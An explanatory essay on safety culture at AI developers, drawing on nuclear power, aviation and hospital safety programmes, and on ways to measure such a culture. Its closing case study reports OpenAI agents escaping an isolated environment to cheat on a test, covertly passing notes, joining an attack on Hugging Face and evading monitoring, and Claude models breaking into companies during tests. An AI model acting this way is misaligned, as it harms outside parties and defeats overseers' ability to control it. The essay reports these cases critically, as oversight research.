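Contributors to a discussion of high-reliability organizations on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, doubted that AI companies could borrow much from such organizations, because nobody understands AI's hazards nearly as well. A pilot's checklist works because investigators know what each item prevents, but an AI developer could copy a nuclear plant's sign-offs and review boards without knowing whether any of them would catch a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Robinson himself conceded that the industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values "are coarse".

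Kroll and colleagues describe how this happens. People start to carry out risk management activities for their own sake, whether or not they reduce risk. Kroll and colleagues think much of the auditing and documentation of AI models is already like this.

INSAG had the same worry about mechanical compliance at nuclear plants. But the questioning attitude it recommended matters most in unfamiliar work, such as the Chernobyl test. So ignorance about AI's hazards is a reason not to copy detailed procedures, but it makes a questioning attitude more valuable.

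Kroll and colleagues go further and argue that AI is less novel than many people assume. They list organizational conditions that preceded earlier disasters and that they also see in the technology industry, including constantly rushed work, weak internal controls and a culture of "no bad news". One of their examples is a model that helped decide which American patients would get extra care. Its developers used past healthcare costs as a measure of how ill each patient was. But Black patients had cost less than equally ill white patients because they had received less care, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been explicitly worried about bias and still missed the mistake, which they could have found without any new science by asking what the cost figures measured.

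This reply is convincing for deployed systems of that sort and for ordinary security failures, but less so for the hazards that worry Robinson most. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of existential risk from future AI, so they agree with him about organizations but not about what those organizations should fear. A habit of treating small errors as warnings also helps only if people can recognize the errors. The crew of the Enterprise knew what a wrong setting on a braking engine was, but a developer may not know which oddities in a model's behavior matter.

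### Research laboratories and power plants

Work at an AI developer is also less routine than work at a power plant. Plant operators try to do the same thing safely thousands of times, while AI researchers are supposed to try things nobody has done before. The carrier crews had long practice, but a developer trains only a few frontier models a year, and each differs from the last.

INSAG anticipated part of this by including separate questions for research and design organizations in INSAG-4. One concerns new results that undermine an old safety analysis, and it applies almost unchanged to AI companies. A researcher there might find that a test used to clear a model for release does not measure what everyone thought it did.

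The history of the other industries also weakens the contrast. The Chernobyl crew was running an experiment, and designers, not operators or pilots, introduced both the reactor's control-rod flaw and the weaknesses of MCAS.

Training a model is also partly an operation that somebody has to watch. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a bug that occurred while they were training a language model on scores from human raters, who had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. A change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write fluent English text of whatever kind the raters liked least. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's andon cord, which lets any worker on an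 assembly line stop production. It would have let any rater halt the training, much as even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck can halt operations.

INSAG wrote its questions for research that supported the safety of a plant somewhere else, whereas at an AI developer the experiment itself may be the dangerous part. The fieldwork on aircraft carriers and air traffic control is of little help with that problem.

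### Learning without a record of accidents

Naval aviators and crash investigators have decades of mistakes to learn from. No AI developer has had a catastrophe of the kind these arguments are about. That is good, but it leaves developers with less to learn from.

Near misses could fill some of the gap, as the reward bug did on a small scale. 爱范儿's account of Robinson's essay describes a more serious one. OpenAI strengthened its controls after the Hugging Face break-in, but a model in training later got around its limits on internet access. The monitoring system was designed to shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff. Developers can learn from such an incident without a disaster, because it shows which layer of defense failed.

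Organizations can also learn the wrong lesson from a near miss. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights. Because those flights landed safely, engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, although the design had never allowed for it.

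Iterative deployment may be especially vulnerable to this. If a developer releases a model with a known weakness and nothing terrible happens, staff can conclude that the weakness was tolerable. But they may have been lucky, or the model may not have been capable enough to do much damage. Because capability changes with the next release, a good record with weaker models is poor evidence about stronger ones.

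The closeness of a near miss is also harder to judge in AI than in aviation. Investigators can measure how far a plane was from a mountain, but when a model evades a restriction and does nothing harmful, people may reasonably disagree about whether harm was close. Kroll and colleagues recommend critical self-examination after near misses, and giving organizations reasons to keep "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong. Such people might at least slow the drift. An industry also learns most from near misses when competitors hear about them. United's warning about the approach to Dulles never reached TWA, and an AI developer has commercial and legal reasons to keep embarrassing incidents private.

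### Whether culture reduces risk predictably

Nobody can calculate how much a safety culture improves safety, even roughly, as an engineer can for the effect of a second pump on a cooling system's reliability. Kroll and colleagues describe safety as an emergent property, meaning that it comes from how people, machines and incentives interact, not from any one of them. In their view, interventions can reduce risk but can never "solve" it. A company that announces a better culture has therefore not shown that its models are safer.

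The best test of deliberately transferring safety culture to another field comes from hospitals that adopted the practices of high-reliability organizations. Two American children's hospitals published detailed results. Both reported the number of serious safety events, in which a departure from proper care seriously harms or kills a patient, per 10,000 patient-days, adjusted to include outpatients.

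| | Cincinnati Children's | Nationwide Children's |
|---|---|---|
| Published account | Muething and colleagues (2012) | Brilli and colleagues (2013) |
| Period | A four-year program, with culture surveys to 2009 | 2010 to 2012 |
| Serious safety events before | 0.9 | 1.15 |
| Serious safety events after | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| Reduction | 67 percent, against a goal of 80 | 83 percent |

At Cincinnati, the average time between serious events rose from about 19 days to 55. The hospital reorganized how it managed safety, trained staff to prevent errors, changed how it investigated events, and publicized the lessons. Staff ratings of the safety culture got worse in the first year before they improved, so an assessor who looked only at the early surveys might have called the program a failure. At Nationwide Children's, deaths fell from 1.0 to 0.75 percent of patients, although the patients were, if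 anything, slightly sicker.

These are large improvements, much larger than the modest correlations in the nuclear surveys would suggest. But neither hospital had a control group, and other hospitals may have been improving over the same years. Hospitals tend to start such programs after a bad period, when the numbers would probably have fallen anyway. The hospitals' own staff also decided which events counted as serious. Both programs combined changes in culture with specific clinical measures, so nobody can say how much the changes in culture contributed.

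The results make it plausible that an organization can import these practices and benefit from them. But they are less encouraging for AI developers than they look. A large hospital harms patients often enough to see within a few years whether its program is working, and a developer trying to prevent a single catastrophe gets no such feedback. The developer could count smaller failures, such as blocked alarms or skipped tests, but would have to assume they share causes with the catastrophe.

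The uncertainty is a good reason not to rely on safety culture alone. It is less of a reason to give up on improving it, since technical safeguards also depend on people. Kroll and colleagues themselves recommend cultural changes, along with senior roles for safety staff and clear records of who is responsible for what.

### Commercial pressure

Even a developer with an excellent safety culture would face competition. If caution delays it by several months, a less careful company may take its customers, its investors and some of its staff. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this competitive pressure as a source of risk separate from organizational failure, and propose safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI as remedies.

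Several departures fit this picture. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026, writing that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not say exactly why he left. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Anthropic recruits heavily on its reputation for safety, so Sharma's remark is more troubling than Hitzig's departure for anyone who hopes that sincere values will be enough. However, the remark is too vague to prove much.

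OpenAI has also repeatedly reorganized its safety staff. It dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024 and lost the leader of its AGI Readiness team that October. When its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, the company merged safety work with research. Mark Chen, an executive, told employees that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to The Next Web. This is a reasonable aim, because a safety team that first sees a model just before its launch can do little except object. But the merger is hard to reconcile with INSAG-4's advice to keep an independent safety unit, because a merged team may have more influence on ordinary decisions but less protection when it wants to stop a launch.

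The companies can point to occasions when they slowed down. Constantin reports that in the week of Robinson's resignation OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman backed the plan. A shelved launch is better evidence than a statement of values because it costs money, and it is the sort of example INSAG asks for in its questions. But OpenAI was under heavy public criticism at the time, and one such decision does not show what the company would do when it faced less criticism. Amodei's appeal to the whole industry also suggests he does not think one company's restraint is enough.

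Critics may worry that talk of culture will replace regulation, since a company can easily praise its own culture with little risk of being contradicted. Bot Mutiny notes that in the same week, AI executives met President Trump and signed a non-binding pledge to add safety controls. The history of nuclear power gives little support for relying on such promises. American plants developed their safety cultures under a regulator that could shut them down, whereas the Soviet regulator was weak.

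Robinson does not present culture as a substitute for regulation either. He wanted the debate to go beyond specific rules and new laws, but he concluded that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside the company. Regulation and culture can support each other, because inspectors depend on staff who will tell them what is wrong, and staff who want to delay a launch are in a stronger position if the law supports them.

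## How the safety culture of an AI developer could be measured

An assessor can judge how seriously an AI developer takes safety by reading its published policies, surveying its staff, sending in outside reviewers, or examining what the company did when safety conflicted with its other goals. Researchers have mostly used published policies because they can read them without anyone's permission.

### Scoring public documents

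*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks, the policies that set out which risks a company tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. The 65 criteria are drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion if it does not mention the subject and 100 percent if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than loose ones ("we may consider").

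Three of the criteria concern culture:

- *Tone from the top* asks whether the framework's language shows a strong commitment to managing risk.
- *Risk culture* asks whether the company commits to building one, or to parts of one such as risk training and safety drills.
- *Speak-up culture* asks for clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to a culture in which employees report breaches of the policy.

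The three criteria count equally toward the culture score, which makes up 10 percent of the governance score. Governance makes up a quarter of the total, so a company that scored zero on all three criteria would lose only 2.5 points out of 100.

Anthropic had the highest culture score, 63 percent. It got 50 for tone because its policy promises not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It also got 50 for risk culture because it requires regular training in information security. It got 90 for speaking up because it promises that staff can report breaches anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy, and that reports about that executive can go to the board. It also promises to protect staff who make reports from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid criticizing the company) in ways that would discourage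 staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more ground, but its scoring is less precise. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: whether the company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much whistleblowing counted.

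Five companies appear in both assessments. The first four columns of figures are percentages from Stelling and colleagues, and the last column is from the index.

| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Culture overall | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50 | 50 | 90 | 63 | B |
| xAI | 50 | 50 | 75 | 58 | F |
| OpenAI | 25 | 10 | 25 | 20 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 10 | 25 | 0 | 12 | C− |
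| Meta | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | D+ |

The two assessments differ most on xAI. Its framework scored 75 for speaking up because xAI promises in it to protect whistleblowers. Its score of 50 for risk culture was based partly on a statement that xAI might survey employees about future developments in AI. But the index's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Stelling and colleagues themselves note that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its test results, although the company had committed in its framework to sharing them.

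A company can score well on this method by writing good promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a company with strong habits but sparse documents would score too low. The index partly corrects for this by looking at behavior. For example, its reviewers thought Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper but had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The Future of Life Institute concluded that companies' stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

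The index has its own bias, since the institute campaigns on AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying the companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". Two of the 37 indicators give companies credit for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, neither of which is good evidence of how a company runs its models.

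Published promises are still useful because staff and regulators can hold a company to them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

### Asking the staff

Anonymous surveys measure more directly what people inside a company think. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, are expected to promote a "healthy risk culture". One sign of such a culture listed in the Code is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns, aware of the channels for doing so, and familiar with the company's safety framework. Other signs include that leaders explain the framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about risk, incentives discourage excessive risk-taking,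 and the company does not retaliate against anyone who takes a well-founded concern to the authorities.

The Code offers these as examples, so a company can comply without running a survey. It sets no pass mark for companies that do run one, and a bad result does not in itself break the law. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding, and following the Code is one way to show compliance with the Act. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, has to show compliance some other way. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026, by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

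An assessor would normally report the response rate and either the average agreement with each survey statement or the share of staff who agree. At American nuclear plants, these scores were only modestly related to safety performance. A further problem at AI companies is that many employees own shares whose value depends on the next model, which may influence how they see its risks.

Resignations can also improve survey results. Suppose 80 of 100 employees feel able to raise concerns and 20 do not. If ten of those 20 leave, the share who feel able rises from 80 to 89 percent, though nothing has changed for anyone who stayed. Averages can also hide a problem in a small team. In a company of 1,000, 95 percent of employees could feel able to raise concerns even if every member of a 50-person safety team were afraid to.

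A more useful survey would be run by an outside body and ask the same questions every year. It would include people who had recently left, and it would report safety staff's answers separately if the group was large enough to keep individuals anonymous. It would ask about events as well as feelings, such as whether respondents had kept quiet about a safety concern in the past year, and why.

### Sending in outsiders

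In one of nuclear power's two established systems of outside review, the IAEA sends Operational Safety Review Teams, made up of experts from several countries, to plants whose governments invite them. According to *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), reviewers assess safety culture by watching people work, reading documents, interviewing and surveying staff, and looking at how the organization has made decisions in the past. They consider factors such as leaders' commitment, training, the reporting of risks and the money spent on safety.

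The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO's teams, which include staff on loan from other plants, visit each plant roughly every two years. They rate it from 1 (best) to 5 and give the rating to the utility's chief executive, but do not publish it. The industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad rating costs the utility money. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid, but it prevents the public from checking whether a plant has improved.

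Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI developers might have to score well on an independent assessment of their safety culture as part of showing a regulator that risks are below a set limit. One of their illustrative limits is a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI-enabled biological weapons cause a major threat to global security. Nobody knows how to convert a culture score into such a probability. A regulator could still treat a poor score as a reason to doubt the rest of the company's evidence, since the people whose culture was assessed also produced that evidence.

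A more detailed proposal comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including models that only its own staff use, with access to staff interviews and governance records. Because culture changes slowly, auditors would review it periodically, and a serious incident or a new release would trigger an extra review. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance:

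- Level 1 is the best of current practice, and auditors at this level still rely heavily on what the company tells them.
- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and a broader view of the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

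For now, then, an auditor's findings about culture depend partly on the company's honesty.

Reviewers could describe what they find on a scale that runs from "pathological" through "bureaucratic" to "generative" cultures, in the sociologist Ron Westrum's terms. In a pathological organization, managers punish people who bring bad news. A bureaucratic organization tends to let the news get lost between departments, while a generative one welcomes it and looks for the cause. The scale suits safety culture because it concerns what happens to information, which reviewers can trace. For example, they could pick ten warnings from the company's records and check who received each one and what that person did.

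A company could still prepare for a visit by coaching staff and tidying its records, or agree to an audit that avoids the difficult questions. The version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored promised outside reviews about once a year, but only to check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. Auditors may also go easy on a client that pays them. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also propose standardizing contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

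AI developers would find it hard to copy INPO's use of reviewers from other plants. American nuclear stations mostly do not compete on reactor secrets, so an engineer from one can review another with little commercial risk, while a reviewer from a rival AI developer might learn secrets worth billions of dollars. Former employees and specialists from other hazardous industries could do some of the reviewing instead.

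### Looking at what a company does

The remaining method is to examine the company's conduct, because actions that require a sacrifice are harder to fake than a policy. An assessor collects dated records of the concerns staff raised and how long the company took to answer, and finds out what later happened to the people who raised them. The assessor also records which launches or training runs the company delayed and what it lost by delaying them.

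No accepted method exists for scoring such records, and the number of reports is as ambiguous here as in aviation. A company can also publicize a delay that does its business little harm, or hide a dispute from outsiders by settling it confidentially.

California's SB 53 should make some of this evidence easier to collect. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on the most serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on what the company has done about a report. The updates leave a record, but an outsider would need the company's permission or a court order to see it.

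### OpenAI from July to October 2026

The questions in the IAEA's INSAG-4 can help organize evidence about conduct. OpenAI's record from July to October 2026 is a good case for testing them because so much of it is public.

In July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the attack came from OpenAI's own models, which had broken out of an isolated environment so that they could cheat on a test the company was giving them. METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

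INSAG-4 includes a question about what staff would do if they saw actions that might reduce safety margins. OpenAI said that it had intentionally not enabled its safeguards for the test, and its monitoring had not flagged the attack even though the agents had been passing notes to each other for months. Testers can have a good reason to switch safeguards off, since they want to know what a model can do without them. Staff may therefore have made a reasonable choice and trusted an isolated environment that failed. A less generous reading is that somebody with a questioning attitude would have asked what would happen if the isolation failed. The most useful evidence would be records of whether anyone gave a warning beforehand and what answer they got. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, and the case may reveal such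 records.

INSAG-4 also asks whether a plant has considered inviting an outside review. OpenAI scores well on this question. In addition to the August investigation, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had deep access for three weeks to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR published the critical results on 22 October. However, a company in the middle of a public scandal may have had little choice but to allow outside review. Deep access also has limits. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable", according to Gioino.

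Another of the questions is "Are the results of safety reviews acted on in a timely way?" The two researchers had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When the researchers began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. In October the company said that it now monitored every such run, and every evaluation, of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. That was about three months after the break-in, faster than the Soviet response to the control-rod flaw, but OpenAI had already disclosed another escape in late September. OpenAI did fix what reviewers found, but it waited for a break-in before monitoring some of its riskiest work.

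The answers differ most on how the company treats people who raise concerns. INSAG-4 asks whether managers reward and publicly recognize them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

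Both accounts could be partly true. A just culture still punishes reckless acts, and a developer has good reasons to control who sees details of its models and security. But a company could also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of critics. To judge between the accounts, an assessor would need to know whether the rule was clear and in writing beforehand, what the researchers had shared, and whether OpenAI had dismissed others who broke the same rule without criticizing the company.

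Even if the dismissals were justified, other staff may conclude that talking to outside evaluators is dangerous. If staff raised fewer concerns after October, that would support the three researchers' fear, unless the company also had fewer problems to report. The case also shows that a published policy is limited evidence of a company's safety culture. In an earlier edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute singled out OpenAI as the only company to publish its whistleblowing policy.

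### Delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

INSAG-4 also asks a question that applies to both companies: when a safety problem delays a plant's startup, do managers use the occasion to show that safety comes first? By late September, OpenAI had paused training twice in three months. Both pauses were costly, but both followed incidents, when continuing would have been hard to defend.

Anthropic's delay looks better by this standard. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The company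 had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement, so the delay risked disappointing new investors.

But there are reasons not to read much into the delay. Smaller-scale research continues during it, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic chose the length itself, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of that time it would have needed anyway. Gioino reports that during tests earlier in the year, Anthropic's Claude models broke into three companies while running without the safety monitoring that the company uses on public versions.

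The delay also contrasts with Anthropic's published policy. In February 2026 the company removed from its framework a promise to pause unilaterally, and the Future of Life Institute urged it to reverse the change. Nine months later, it unilaterally delayed training. Anthropic's safety culture would therefore seem to have worsened over the year to an assessor who scored only documents, but improved to one who looked only at delays. Both could agree that a delay is more useful to outsiders if the company has promised it in advance, because they can tell when it fails to happen.
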